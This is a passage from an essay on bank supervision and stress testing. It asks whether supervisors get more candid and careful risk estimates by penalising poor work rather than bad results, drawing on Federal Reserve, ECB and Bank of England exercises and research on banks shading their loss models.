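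Many banks probably face something between the two disclosure rules, since a supervisor can ask to see internal papers like the one Birch Bank wrote for its board.

Regulators can order firms to investigate risks that the firms would rather ignore, but they often don't know enough to specify the work. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, which regulators know too little to do. They point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test the durability of the brake cables. With a new kind of risk, a bank supervisor may not know which tests to require.

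### What a firm gains by knowing

Firms also have their own reasons to investigate risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must disclose everything it learns still benefits from the information, because it can set a price that suits the actual risk. A bank that understands the risks of its office loans can likewise charge more for the risky ones or stop making them.

This private value is usually less than the value to society. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to investigate too little under compulsory disclosure, because a firm cannot collect all the benefit its customers get from better information. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. The gap could be wider for a bank, since its failure can hurt depositors, other banks and taxpayers who have no dealings with it.

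How much work firms do without stakes depends mostly on the private value of finding a weakness. If that value were 12 instead of 4 for each of the 400 firms, *e* would triple from 0.1 to 0.3 without stakes, but would rise only from 0.7 to 0.9 with them. Firms would then do three times as much work with stakes as without, instead of seven times as much.

A bank gains most from understanding risks that could soon cost its shareholders money, such as a fall in office prices or a failed backup, so it will probably look into them to some extent whatever the supervisor promises. It gains much less from working out how climate change will affect its mortgages in 30 years, when most of those loans will have been repaid and the managers who paid for the analysis will have retired.

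## A third view: penalise poor work, not bad results

A supervisor could penalise careless work without penalising the losses or weaknesses that careful work uncovers. Both arguments so far leave out this option because they treat stakes as a single quantity that a supervisor raises or lowers. Under this approach, Ash Bank, which did the work and reported the answer, would face no penalty. Birch Bank, which did the work and hid the answer, would have much less reason to hide it. Only the careless banks, Cedar and Elm, would risk a penalty.

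In the illustration with 400 firms, suppose the supervisor drops every charge that depends on the result and instead charges 6 to any firm that cannot show it has done the work. An answer now saves a firm 6 whether it is good or bad, and the chance to repair a weakness is still worth 1 on average. The total is 7, the same as under the original stakes, so *e* returns to 0.7. A charge of 6 has the same effect as the earlier charge of 8 because only firms that turned out strong, three-quarters of the total, could avoid the earlier one.

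Firms also report whatever they find, since they are penalised no more for a bad answer than for a good one. Of the 280 firms that do the work, 210 prove they are strong and 70 admit a weakness. No firm admitted a weakness when the result had consequences, and only ten did when nothing had consequences. The firms also pay less in total. Now 120 firms pay 6 each, or 720, whereas 190 silent firms paid 8 each, or 1,520, when the result had consequences.

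All this assumes that the supervisor can tell which firms have done the work.

### Citigroup's capital plan

The Federal Reserve once had a power of roughly this kind. Under a rule it adopted in 2011, large American banks had to submit a capital plan each year, with their proposed payouts to shareholders and the analysis showing they could afford them. The Federal Reserve ran its own stress test on the plan and could block the payouts if the bank's capital fell too low. It could also make a "qualitative objection" if it found the bank's analysis or planning unreliable. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) says this second power was originally introduced because banks had managed their risks badly in the financial crisis and needed strong incentives to improve.

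In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans, four of them on qualitative grounds. Its *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) gives each bank's lowest capital ratio in the severe scenario, which had to stay above 5 per cent. HSBC, Santander and RBS Citizens here refer to the American businesses of foreign banks.

| Bank | Lowest capital ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
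| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection to the work |
| Santander | 7.9% | Objection to the work |
| HSBC | 6.6% | Objection to the work |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection to the work |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Bank of America | 5.3% | No objection, after it reduced its planned payouts |
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection to the numbers |

Citigroup's ratio already accounted for the payouts it wanted to make, and eight banks with lower ratios passed. The Federal Reserve objected because Citigroup could not adequately project revenue and losses in material parts of its global business, and because its own scenarios did not cover the full range of its activities. No single deficiency would have justified an objection, but supervisors had pointed some of them out before and Citigroup had not improved enough. Zions, by contrast, had too little capital, but the Federal Reserve found no critical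 fault in its planning.

The penalty was substantial. BuzzFeed News' *Federal Reserve Rejects Citi's Buyback And Dividend Plans* (2014) reports that Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares but had to keep buybacks at their existing level, which had been $1.2 billion in 2013. Its share price fell by more than 5 per cent that evening. Its chief executive, Michael Corbat, protested in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed rejects Citigroup dividend, buyback plans after stress test* (2014) that Citigroup was among the best-capitalised financial institutions in the world, but the Federal Reserve had not objected to its level of capital.

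Citigroup passed the following year. Reuters' *Citi's Corbat says stress test efforts 'far from over'* reported that Corbat had staked his job on never failing the test again and had put the head of the group's main banking subsidiary in charge of the next submission.

### What the threat bought

Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment and Risk Management*, looked for the same response across the industry. They collected online job advertisements posted from 2010 to 2021 by the 38 banks that had ever been through the Federal Reserve's capital planning tests, and counted the advertisements that asked for stress-testing skills. These made up 1.2 per cent of an average bank's advertisements. The share rose by about 0.29 percentage points in the year before a test, roughly a quarter of the average.

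Hiring rose again after a bank failed the test. Schneider and colleagues scored each outcome as 0 for a pass, 1 for a pass on condition that the bank improved its practices, and 2 for an objection. This score had a larger effect on hiring than the capital the bank had projected it would lose, and they attribute this difference mainly to the qualitative review. The score also counts quantitative failures, so it doesn't measure only penalties for poor work, but the hiring is what we would expect from a bank trying to avoid such penalties.

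The hiring was narrow, however. In the published version of the same paper, Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2025) emphasise that the tests had no effect on demand for the more than 90 per cent of risk-management jobs not linked to passing them. The tested banks did advertise more of these other jobs as the decade went on, but apparently not because of the tests.

Still, in the 2023 version, banks that advertised more stress-test jobs later became less exposed to a market crash, and jobs that required an advanced degree or quantitative skills accounted for the effect. The effect was modest, and the banks may have been changing in other ways at the same time, but the new staff probably did more than prepare documents for the supervisor.

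The regime is much weaker evidence about candour, because results had consequences too. A bank whose ratio fell below 5 per cent could be refused an increase in its payouts, as Zions was. The regime also did not clearly separate the quality of a bank's work from the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve could object on qualitative grounds if a bank had "material unresolved supervisory issues", even if these did not concern its analysis. A bank that admitted a weakness and was slow to fix it could therefore give the Federal Reserve a reason to object.

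### The end of the objection

The Federal Reserve exempted smaller and simpler banks from the qualitative objection in 2017. In March 2019 it ended the objection for most of the others, leaving only five of that year's 18 banks subject to it (Federal Reserve, 2019). It planned to exempt almost all of those five by 2021. It reasoned that the incentive had worked, because by 2018 most banks met its expectations for capital planning or came close.

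Several commenters on the proposal argued that a judgement about a bank's planning belonged in ordinary supervision, where it would not surprise the markets. One of the two who wanted to keep the objection said it helped ensure the integrity of the data that banks used in their stress tests.

After 2019, a bank with weak planning no longer faced a public objection that restricted its payouts, but it could still receive a poor supervisory rating or face enforcement action.

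If the third view is right, we would expect banks to have put less effort into their plans after the change. The evidence is hard to interpret. Schneider and colleagues found that advertisements for stress-test jobs fell, but the fall began after 2017, when the Federal Reserve's leadership on supervision changed, and the pandemic disrupted hiring soon after the rule changed. In a 2019 review, the Federal Reserve found that a few banks still had weaknesses in their planning after several years of qualitative assessment, so the incentive did not work at every bank even while it was in place.

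### Two capital demands in Europe

The ECB's 2025 stress test separated work from results more explicitly. The size of a bank's projected capital loss was a key input to its Pillar 2 guidance, which is not legally binding. The quality of the bank's work on the test fed into the governance part of the SREP and could influence its Pillar 2 requirement, which is binding.

The ECB scored each bank's work on a four-level scale, using measures of how well it handled the data requirements and how it responded to requests during the test. Supervisors added their own assessment of how the bank performed while they challenged its submission. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) judged the submissions good enough overall, but found that many banks still had deficient systems for collecting and reporting data on their risks. Some were also poor at estimating losses in particular industries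 or on loans to heavily indebted companies.

Under the escalating response the report describes, a bank could face a higher binding requirement, enforcement action or sanctions if it had severe weaknesses, for instance in successive stress tests, and its board had not seriously tried to fix them. The Federal Reserve had similarly counted Citigroup's failure to improve against the bank.

Penalising poor work can discourage firms from admitting it. Cedar Bank admitted that its valuations were old and unchecked, while Elm Bank disguised the same careless work as a thorough review. A penalty for poor work would fall on Cedar first, because it confessed, and next year Cedar may disguise its work too. Firms would then be franker about their losses but less frank about how they had estimated them. Patience helps here, because if the supervisor penalises only shortcomings that a firm leaves unrepaired,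 Cedar can safely admit them once.

The ECB's split shows that a supervisor can grade work and results separately for 96 banks at once and use the two grades for different purposes. It can't show what happens when results have no consequences, because a bank that projected a larger capital loss could still expect higher guidance. Stress test performance is also only one of many things supervisors consider when they assess a bank's governance, so a manager deciding how many analysts to assign would probably struggle to predict the penalty for a careless submission.

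### Work on paper

The main objection to the third view is that supervisors cannot see effort, only documents, and firms can learn to produce documents that make them look diligent. Elm Bank's covering note, for example, took an afternoon to write. Some of the ECB's measures have this problem, since a bank can deliver clean data on time and answer every question promptly while relying on a crude model.

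Suppose that, in the illustration, firms that have not done the work can pass off a hollow report as a real one half the time, at no cost. The expected charge for not working falls from 6 to 3, so an answer is worth 4 instead of 7, and *e* drops to 0.4. Only 160 firms do the work, and 40 of them admit a weakness. Of the other 240, half are caught and half get away with reporting that they are sound. The supervisor receives 240 clean reports, of which 120 have no work behind them, and 30 of those 120 come from weak firms. It still learns of more weaknesses than it would with no stakes, but it can no longer trust a clean report.

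Banks also hire consultants to help with their documents. Schneider and colleagues cite an estimate that banks' worldwide spending on consultants rose from $16 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2015, with much of it going on stress tests. Some of that money surely paid for better analysis, but consultants who have seen many submissions pass can also help a bank make its own look like those.

Judging work also leaves more room for influence than judging numbers does. *Bank Stress Testing* (2022), an earlier study by the same three economists, found some evidence that banks with connections to regulators were less likely to fail the qualitative part of the American test. It found no such pattern in the quantitative part. The study describes the effect as generally weak, so it is better treated as a reason for care than as firm evidence.

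Defenders of the third view can reply that a supervisor does not have to rely on documents, because it can make its own estimate. It would settle on a figure before seeing the bank's and keep it secret until the bank had submitted, since a bank that could guess the figure might copy it. The ECB already does part of this. As Kok, Müller and Pancaro describe in *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-wide Stress Test*, it compares submissions with its own "challenger" models and asks banks about meaningful differences. To penalise only poor work, the supervisor would have to treat a bank's estimate that was too high as seriously as one that was too low. That would bring a bank as close as it could get to the position of the American students whom Gneezy and colleagues paid for correct answers.

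Spot checks need less modelling. If Elm Bank claims to have revalued 300 buildings but skipped 90, a supervisor that examines ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of those skipped. If the bank skipped only six, the chance is 19 per cent, so a small sample is much more likely to reveal widespread neglect than isolated gaps. The supervisor can make up for checking few firms by charging more. In the illustration, if it checked one firm in four and always recognised hollow work when it did, a charge of 24 would deter as well as a certain charge of 6. But a charge that large would be very unfair to a firm that had worked hard but kept poor records.

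The ECB's 2024 cyber test offers some evidence that close checking can change banks' behaviour even when capital is not directly at stake. Abidi and colleagues found that after the ECB announced the test, banks that lagged in cybersecurity raised their investment in it by about 80 per cent relative to their peers. The increase was larger among laggards under intense supervision. This supports the third view only indirectly, because the banks spent the money on reducing a weakness rather than measuring it, and the findings could still affect capital through the SREP.

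A supervisor can also compare firms that hold the same exposure, such as several banks that have lent to one property company. If their estimates of the loss differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Ash Bank was the outlier among four banks with identical loans, and it was right. Penalising outliers would teach banks to agree with each other, so the supervisor would do better to ask all four how they reached their figures.

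These checks are easiest on ordinary loans, where the supervisor has data and a fair idea of the answer. For a new kind of risk it may have neither, which makes blind re-estimation of little use. The supervisor can still verify that a firm did the work it described. For example, an inspector who does not know how much a bank would lose in a flood can confirm that the bank collected flood records for its mortgaged houses. But a firm that carefully collected the wrong records would also pass that inspection.

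## How far firms shade results when the exercise counts

A firm shades a result when it reports something better than it believes. Removing the stakes can make firms more candid only if the stakes were leading them to shade. If banks shade very little even when their capital depends on the result, a promise of no consequences will make them only slightly more candid, and they may still put in less effort.

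### How a bank can shade

In the EU-wide test, banks run their own models, so a bank can lower its projected loss without entering any false figures. It has to choose a model that links loan losses to the economy, and several models may fit past data about equally well. Suppose Birch Bank has two such models, both starting from a yearly loss of 0.5 per cent of loans. The first adds 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point rise in unemployment, and the second adds 0.2 percentage points for each 1 per cent fall in output.

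| Scenario | Unemployment model | Output model |
|---|---|---|
| First test: unemployment up 5 points, output down 5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Second test: unemployment up 3 points, output down 7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

If Birch uses the output model in the first test and the unemployment model in the second, it lowers its projected loss by half a percentage point each time, or £250 million on £50 billion of loans. Its modellers could defend either choice, and only the switch between models looks suspicious.

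The bank also has to make assumptions where its data don't give an answer, such as how much it would recover by selling a bankrupt borrower's property. If the rules let it, it can also count on "management actions", the steps it says it would take in a crisis, such as cutting costs or lending less. The EU-wide test rules out many of these by holding the balance sheet constant, but it still lets the bank choose its model.

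American banks don't have that choice, because the Federal Reserve runs the models, but they can still change what they hold, which is easier if they can guess the result in advance. *Modeling Your Stress Away*, by the Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), cites research that found banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 American tests to be almost perfectly correlated. The short-term hedges that Barr described are this kind of gaming, and more candour would not prevent them.

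### Models that suited the scenario

Niepmann and Stebunovs examined whether banks switched models between the EU-wide tests of 2014 and 2016. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, year and scenario. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these figures to work out roughly how strongly the projections of 50 banks responded to growth, unemployment and inflation in each test. They then applied each year's models to the other year's scenario and loans. The table gives the total losses in the severe scenario.

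| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

In both 2014 and 2016, the models banks used projected lower losses than the other year's models would have. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been about a third higher.

Banks also revise their models for good reasons, such as a shift to safer borrowers. Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for this using changes in the risk weights on the banks' loans. They still found that the banks with the most to lose from the new scenario had changed their models in ways that reduced losses most. The reductions were also larger in countries that accounted for more of a bank's lending, where they would most reduce its total losses.

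After this allowance for risk, the new models reduced the average bank's projected losses by an amount equal to 1.7 per cent of its highest-quality capital. For the ten banks that benefited most, the average reduction was 15 per cent of that capital. At a bank with a capital ratio of 12 per cent, these reductions would raise the ratio by 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The average bank's ratio fell by about 3 points in the 2014 test, so the typical benefit was small, but a few banks may have avoided a large part of the fall. The figure for the top ten is probably too high, because the estimates are rough and some banks will be in that group only because their reductions were overestimated.

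Investors seem to have noticed. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, share prices did better at banks whose new models had reduced projected losses more. The cost of insuring those banks' debt tended to rise, though this link was weaker. If investors had thought the banks' loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements, which are good for shareholders and bad for the banks' creditors.

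The method estimates what each bank's 2014 model would have projected in the 2016 scenario, and uses that estimate to measure both how hard the new scenario would have hit the bank and how far the bank softened its model. If the estimate is too high, the bank will appear to have faced a harsher scenario and to have softened its model more, even if it did not soften it at all. Niepmann and Stebunovs got similar results when they measured the model changes under the 2014 scenario instead, so such errors probably do not explain the whole pattern.

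They also found that the 2016 models explained banks' actual losses about as well as the 2014 models did. This fits the example of Birch Bank, which chose between two equally good models. A supervisor who checked only whether a model fitted past losses would therefore have had no reason to object.

### What supervisors' checks change

The EBA publishes projections only after supervisors have challenged them, so supervisors may have caused some of the model changes. Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, an article for the ECB, repeated the analysis with confidential data on 85 banks and found that the pattern largely held in the banks' original submissions too. Quality assurance therefore had not created the pattern, and apparently had not removed it.

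The pattern was stronger among banks in the EBA's sample, whose individual results are published, than among banks that the ECB tested in parallel, whose results normally stay private. Kok and colleagues think this is because the EBA banks rely more on internal models. But banks may also shade published results to impress investors, and a promise not to use the results to set capital requirements would not remove that incentive. The comparison can't show whether publication matters, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

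Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, objected that the analysis left out each bank's starting default rate, which affects future losses. Kok and colleagues accept the criticism as valid in principle, but reply that their statistical method should capture many of the differences in starting points. They also do not rule out innocent reasons for the model changes.

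Quality assurance limits how far a bank can shade its projections. If a projection differs materially from the ECB's own estimate or from other banks' projections, the ECB raises a "flag", and the bank must change the figure or produce evidence for it. If the ECB is still unconvinced in the third and last cycle, it tells the bank to adopt its own view. A bank can still shade its projections by amounts too small to trigger a flag.

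The checks may also affect what banks do afterwards. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks that took part in the 2016 test with 69 smaller ones that did not. Between 2015 and 2017, the average risk weight on the tested banks' loans fell by about 4.2 percentage points relative to the others. Among the tested banks, those with more flags than the median reduced their average risk weight by 5.6 points more than the rest. The amount of capital the flags put at risk made no clear difference, so banks may have responded more to the supervisors' attention than to the threat to their capital. However, this is evidence about how much risk banks take, which can fall without banks becoming franker about it.

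### Several estimates of one borrower

Shading is easier to detect when several banks estimate the same thing. Banks often share a large corporate loan, and American supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. That probability depends on the borrower, so honest banks with the same information should roughly agree.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same loans. The data, described in an earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), cover 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69 per cent above it. A bank's estimated default probabilities were about 0.07 points lower for each percentage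 point drop in its capital ratio. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point.

Differences of this size greatly affect how much capital a bank needs. Plosser and Santos calculate that reducing the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent would lower its risk weight from about 90 to 75 per cent, so the bank would need a sixth less capital for that loan.

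Plosser and Santos found the same relationship between low capital and low risk estimates within individual banks over time, so it cannot be explained by some banks always being more optimistic and therefore holding less capital. The relationship was stronger for large loans, which affect capital more, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. It was also at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves and had little choice about taking part, which suggests that banks with little capital were not just joining the loans they felt good about.

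The interest rates that banks charged are perhaps the best evidence about candour. At banks with little capital, the default estimates given to supervisors explained less of the variation in interest rates than they did at other banks. The banks with little capital seem to have set their rates using information that they left out of those estimates.

Comparisons between banks can't show how far the whole group is from the truth, because if every bank understates the risk, the median is too low as well. The estimates were also made under the everyday capital rules, which, Plosser and Santos point out, specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. Stress test submissions get closer attention, so less shading may remain in them.

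### Tests that predicted real losses

The main evidence that shading is modest comes from comparing a stress test with what happened next. The severe scenario in a test almost never occurs, so nobody can check its projections directly. In *Back-testing European stress tests*, Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) instead estimated how each bank's projected losses in the 2014 test responded to the economy (a method Niepmann and Stebunovs later borrowed). They then put in the growth, inflation and unemployment that actually followed, and compared the predicted losses with those that about 90 banks reported.

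The test's predictions were quite good, explaining 43 per cent of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from its baseline forecast in 2014 and 21 per cent in 2015. Camara and colleagues found no sign that the test was more lenient with large or government-controlled banks. The results were informative even though the 2014 test had serious consequences, with 25 banks falling short in the test and the accompanying asset review.

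They did find leniency in some countries. Relative to the average bank, Italian banks' losses exceeded predictions by 0.8 per cent of their loans, and Spanish banks' by 0.3 per cent. The excess was generally larger in countries whose banking systems had already been weak. The predictions also missed the worst cases, which worry supervisors most. Over 2013 to 2015 the median bank's loss was 0.52 per cent of its loans, close to the predicted 0.49 per cent, but the mean was 1.15 per cent against a predicted 0.75 per cent.

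Predictions based on the 2011 test were much worse, explaining hardly any of the departures from the baseline, although the published data were also less detailed. National supervisors and the EBA checked that test, whereas the ECB oversaw the checking in 2014. Camara and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to central supervision and partly to Europe's better arrangements for rescuing banks, which make it safer for authorities to publish bad news. Both tests had stakes, so the difference suggests that a supervisor can get much better information without lowering them.

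This evidence has two limits. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the baseline forecast, so the comparison is little guide to banks' projections for a deep recession, where understating losses helps a bank most. The figures had also gone through supervisors' quality assurance before publication, so their accuracy may be due more to supervisors than to banks.

The studies are compatible, because a test can rank banks fairly well and predict typical losses even when individual banks choose the models that suit them. For ordinary loans, supervisors who check carefully already seem to get usable figures from most large banks, and would probably gain little candour by dropping the capital consequences. They could gain more where their checks are weak, as they usually are for new risks, but these studies did not measure shading in those areas.

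### Assuming the risk away

Firms can also understate a risk without meaning to. According to the Climate Financial Risk Forum's *Learning from the 2021/22 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES) Exercise* (2023), a guide from a group that British regulators convene, the Bank of England learned from its earlier five-year stress tests that firms could inadvertently make assumptions that removed the risk. This influenced the design of the CBES, whose 30-year scenarios would have magnified the problem.

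Suppose a bank has lent £10 billion on houses that are likely to flood, and assumes it will cut this lending by 10 per cent a year. After five years it still has £5.9 billion of the loans, so a five-year test captures most of the risk. After 30 years it has only about £420 million. If floods then destroy a fifth of the loans' value, the bank loses about £85 million, compared with £2 billion if it had not cut its lending. Its managers may sincerely intend to cut back, but every other bank may be planning to do the same, and they cannot all succeed because somebody has to hold the loans.

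The Bank of England's discussion paper, *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change* (2019), proposed that firms first estimate their losses on a fixed balance sheet and then explain how they would adapt. The Bank could then add up the firms' plans and see their combined effect on the financial system. The final version of the exercise used balance sheets from the end of 2020 and asked about management actions separately. Some participants told the Climate Financial Risk Forum that the fixed balance sheet exaggerated certain risks, which is likely, since few firms would do nothing for 30 years.

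The Bank imposed this rule on an exercise that put no capital at stake, so it evidently did not expect the promise of no consequences to prevent over-optimistic assumptions. Some of the optimism in ordinary stress tests is probably sincere and would remain if supervisors removed the stakes.

### The same banks with and without stakes

A supervisor would need to test the same firms on the same exposures, with and without consequences, to find out how much shading the stakes cause. It could ask each of 40 banks to estimate the risk of 1,000 loans, and tell the bank beforehand which 500 estimates, chosen at random, would count towards its capital requirement. The two halves would be equally risky on average. If the bank shaded, its estimates would be lower for the loans that counted, and too low compared with later defaults. If it neglected the loans that didn't count, its estimates for those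 would be more erratic, but not necessarily lower. The supervisor could therefore measure candour and effort separately.

The closest thing to a test of such shading comes from Germany, where banks began using their own models to set capital requirements for some loans while fixed rules still applied to others. A bank's estimate of a borrower's risk affected its capital requirement only for the loans covered by its models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that the estimates banks used for regulatory purposes understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Plosser and Santos, describing an earlier version of the study, say that banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans where the estimate counted, yet those loans defaulted more often.

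This is the best evidence that stakes cause shading, and the effect is large compared with the default rates of most corporate borrowers. But the loans did not move to the new system in random order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And because the German banks needed good estimates for their lending anyway, the comparison provides little evidence about effort when nothing is at stake.

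## What firms submitted when capital was not at stake

Since 2021, supervisors in Britain, the euro area and the United States have run at least five exercises whose results did not directly change any firm's capital requirement.

| Exercise | Firms | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England climate exercise (CBES), 2021–22 | 18 banks and insurers | Estimate losses over 30 years in three climate scenarios |
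| ECB climate test, 2022 | 104 banks, 41 of which projected losses | Describe their methods and their lending to polluting industries, and project losses in several scenarios |
| Federal Reserve climate pilot, 2023 | 6 banks | Estimate how climate change and climate policy would affect selected loans |
| ECB cyber test, 2024 | 109 banks | Show how they would recover from a successful cyberattack |
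| ECB geopolitical test, 2026 | 110 banks | Work out which events would cost them a given amount of capital |

These exercises show roughly how hard firms worked, and what they admitted, when promised that their capital was not at stake. They can't show how much that promise changed firms' behaviour, because no firm also took the same test with its capital at stake.

### The Bank of England's climate exercise

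The CBES covered seven banks and building societies, including Barclays and HSBC, and 11 insurers. The banks accounted for about 70 per cent of British banks' lending to households and businesses in the country. According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), each firm had to consider three versions of the next 30 years:

- Early Action: governments steadily raise the cost of emitting carbon dioxide, from about $30 a tonne at the end of 2020 to just under $900 in 2050.
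- Late Action: the cost stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs steeply to more than $1,000 by 2050. The sudden change causes a recession, and British unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent.
- No Additional Action: governments do nothing more, and by 2050 the world is 3.3°C warmer than before industrialisation, with worse floods and storms. Scientists would expect this much warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought it forward so that the damage would fall within the 30 years.

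Banks estimated how much they would lose on their loans in each scenario. For their largest corporate borrowers, they had to estimate losses company by company and judge whether each company's plan for cutting its emissions was credible. Insurers estimated how far their investments would fall in value and how much their claims would rise. Some insurers also estimated how many of their policies would have to pay out in seven hypothetical lawsuits, such as one against a company that had misled customers about how green it was. Every firm answered a questionnaire about how it managed climate risk and described what it would do in each scenario.

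The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) ran to more than 60 pages, with separate data templates for banks and insurers, rules on data quality, and a list of climate data that the Bank supplied for optional use.

In February 2022, eight months after the launch, the Bank of England began a second round of questions, which covered only how firms would respond to the scenarios. Firms had reason to expect this, because the Bank had said at the launch that it planned two rounds but might drop the second.

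### How good the figures were

Banks projected their highest losses in the Late Action scenario, about £110 billion more over the 30 years than without climate risks. Across firms and scenarios, projected losses averaged about 10 to 15 per cent of annual profits. The Bank of England warned that these estimates were very uncertain.

One sign of this was how much banks disagreed about the same customers. About a fifth of their most significant corporate lending was to companies that another participant had also lent to. For these companies, the highest loss-rate estimate was on average about ten times the lowest. Bank staff recalculated every lender's losses using the highest estimate for each company, then using the lowest. In the Early Action scenario, each £100 million of submitted losses became £231 million with the highest estimates and £21 million with the lowest.

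Some of this disagreement was reasonable, because banks had made different kinds of loan to the same company and took different views of whether it would carry out its plans. The differences also partly cancelled out across a portfolio, where the highest total corporate loss rate was typically only about twice the lowest. Among the American banks that Plosser and Santos studied, whose estimates did affect their capital, the gap between the most and least pessimistic was also a little over twofold. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but banks evidently disagree this much even when capital is at stake.

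Insurers seem to have underestimated weather damage. They expected their average annual losses on British policies to be about 50 per cent higher by the end of the No Additional Action scenario. Bank staff tried more cautious assumptions and found that the increase could be up to four times as large, which would triple annual losses. This figure came from a sensitivity test, so it is closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate. Staff also thought that, in two of the three scenarios, life insurers' investment losses could be around 50 per cent higher than submitted.

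The Bank of England's evidence suggests that insurers' low loss estimates in the CBES came mostly from crude modelling. Insurers that recognised the limits of their models and adjusted the models to fit the scenario typically projected much larger losses, so the more careful firms looked riskier, as Ash Bank did. Insurers had no capital requirement to protect, though they may still have preferred low figures because the results could inform later rules. In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor might suspect that a firm with such low figures had deliberately understated its losses. But some low estimates in those tests may also come from weak work, and removing the stakes would not correct them.

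Firms bought many of their models from outside suppliers. Few banks had built their own, and only one respondent to the Climate Financial Risk Forum's survey of participants reported using no outside supplier. Several firms relied on the same few suppliers. A bank that has never needed a flood model may be wise to buy one, but it still has to check whether the model fits. The Bank of England found that banks varied in how well they understood the models they had bought, and that a large proportion of general insurers could not make their models match the scenario. Participants partly blamed the Bank, because most existing models are built around standard climate pathways that the CBES did not use.

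### Low effort, low ability or missing data

A firm may submit a poor estimate because it did not try, because its staff did not know how to do the work, or because the information did not exist. The weaknesses in the CBES support the claim about effort only if they came from a failure to try.

Comparing firms with the same gap in their data can show whether missing information was the real obstacle. In three cases, some firms could have done more with what was available. Much of Britain's housing had no up-to-date energy certificate, which affected every mortgage lender. The Bank of England praised lenders that had estimated the missing ratings from homes of a similar type and age. Life insurers all held investments through funds, which makes it harder to see which companies they have money in. Most looked through the funds to the underlying holdings, but some did not. Some banks considered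 only flooding as a physical risk to mortgages, although other participants had bought data on subsidence and coastal damage.

These comparisons don't show whether the weaker firms lacked the will or the skill. Easy questions help distinguish the two, because a firm needs little data or expertise to answer them well. The Bank thought banks could have applied cross-checks to their projections more consistently. Comparing a complicated estimate with a simple one is easy, so skipping it looks more like low effort than low ability.

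Asking a firm what it would do in each scenario also takes fairly little effort. Most firms gave much the same answer for all three scenarios. They submitted their existing net-zero plans, generally without tailoring them, even for the scenario in which governments had given up on climate policy. This could reflect low effort, but there are other explanations. The Bank accepted that firms found the question hard partly because they had to guess the details of government policy. Firms had also published these plans, and may have been reluctant to tell a regulator that they would abandon them.

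If a firm gives a better answer when asked again a few months later, missing data and skills are unlikely to explain its first answer, since neither changes much in that time. In the second round, the Bank asked firms to describe their business opportunities in more detail, and to suppose that their competitors were doing the same as they were or that their losses were twice as high. Banks reported more opportunities and described them more fully. They also recognised that if no other lender stepped in, they might not be able to withdraw credit from small borrowers without bankrupting them. They could probably have worked this out in the first round, but the Bank had not asked them so directly. Better questions may therefore explain as much of the improvement as extra effort does.

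Not every answer improved in the second round. The Bank found some of the reasoning well thought out and some of it less coherent. To test more cleanly whether lack of effort had weakened the earlier answers, a supervisor could repeat a question word for word, tell half the firms beforehand that it would grade their reasoning, and see whether only those firms improved.

Other weaknesses concerned firms' own records. Banks consistently struggled to assign their large corporate customers to industries, and several insurers struggled to total their policies by contract wording. The firms had this information but had not organised it to answer such questions. This is mostly a problem of ability, which higher stakes do not quickly fix. Tarullo remembered American banks taking days to add up a single exposure during a financial crisis, when the stakes were extremely high.

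### What the participants reported

Firms described the CBES as hard work. The Climate Financial Risk Forum surveyed 37 people at 15 of the 18 participating firms between June and August 2022. On a scale where 5 meant about as difficult as a routine stress test and 10 meant extremely difficult, 67 per cent of respondents rated the exercise at 8 or more. Over 90 per cent agreed that it had improved their firm's technical ability to run climate stress tests. Just under 20 per cent reported some harm, citing the demands on their resources, short deadlines, late instructions from the Bank and a clash with other work during a difficult period.

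These answers need some discounting. More than half of the respondents had led their firm's work on the CBES or were the senior managers responsible for climate risk, so they had reason to describe the exercise as hard and worthwhile. The Bank had published its results in May, before the survey opened, and the Forum thought this had probably influenced the answers. The Forum described its findings as deliberately one-sided because it wanted to record the participants' view. A difficulty rating is also a poor measure of effort, since people can find a task very hard and give up early.

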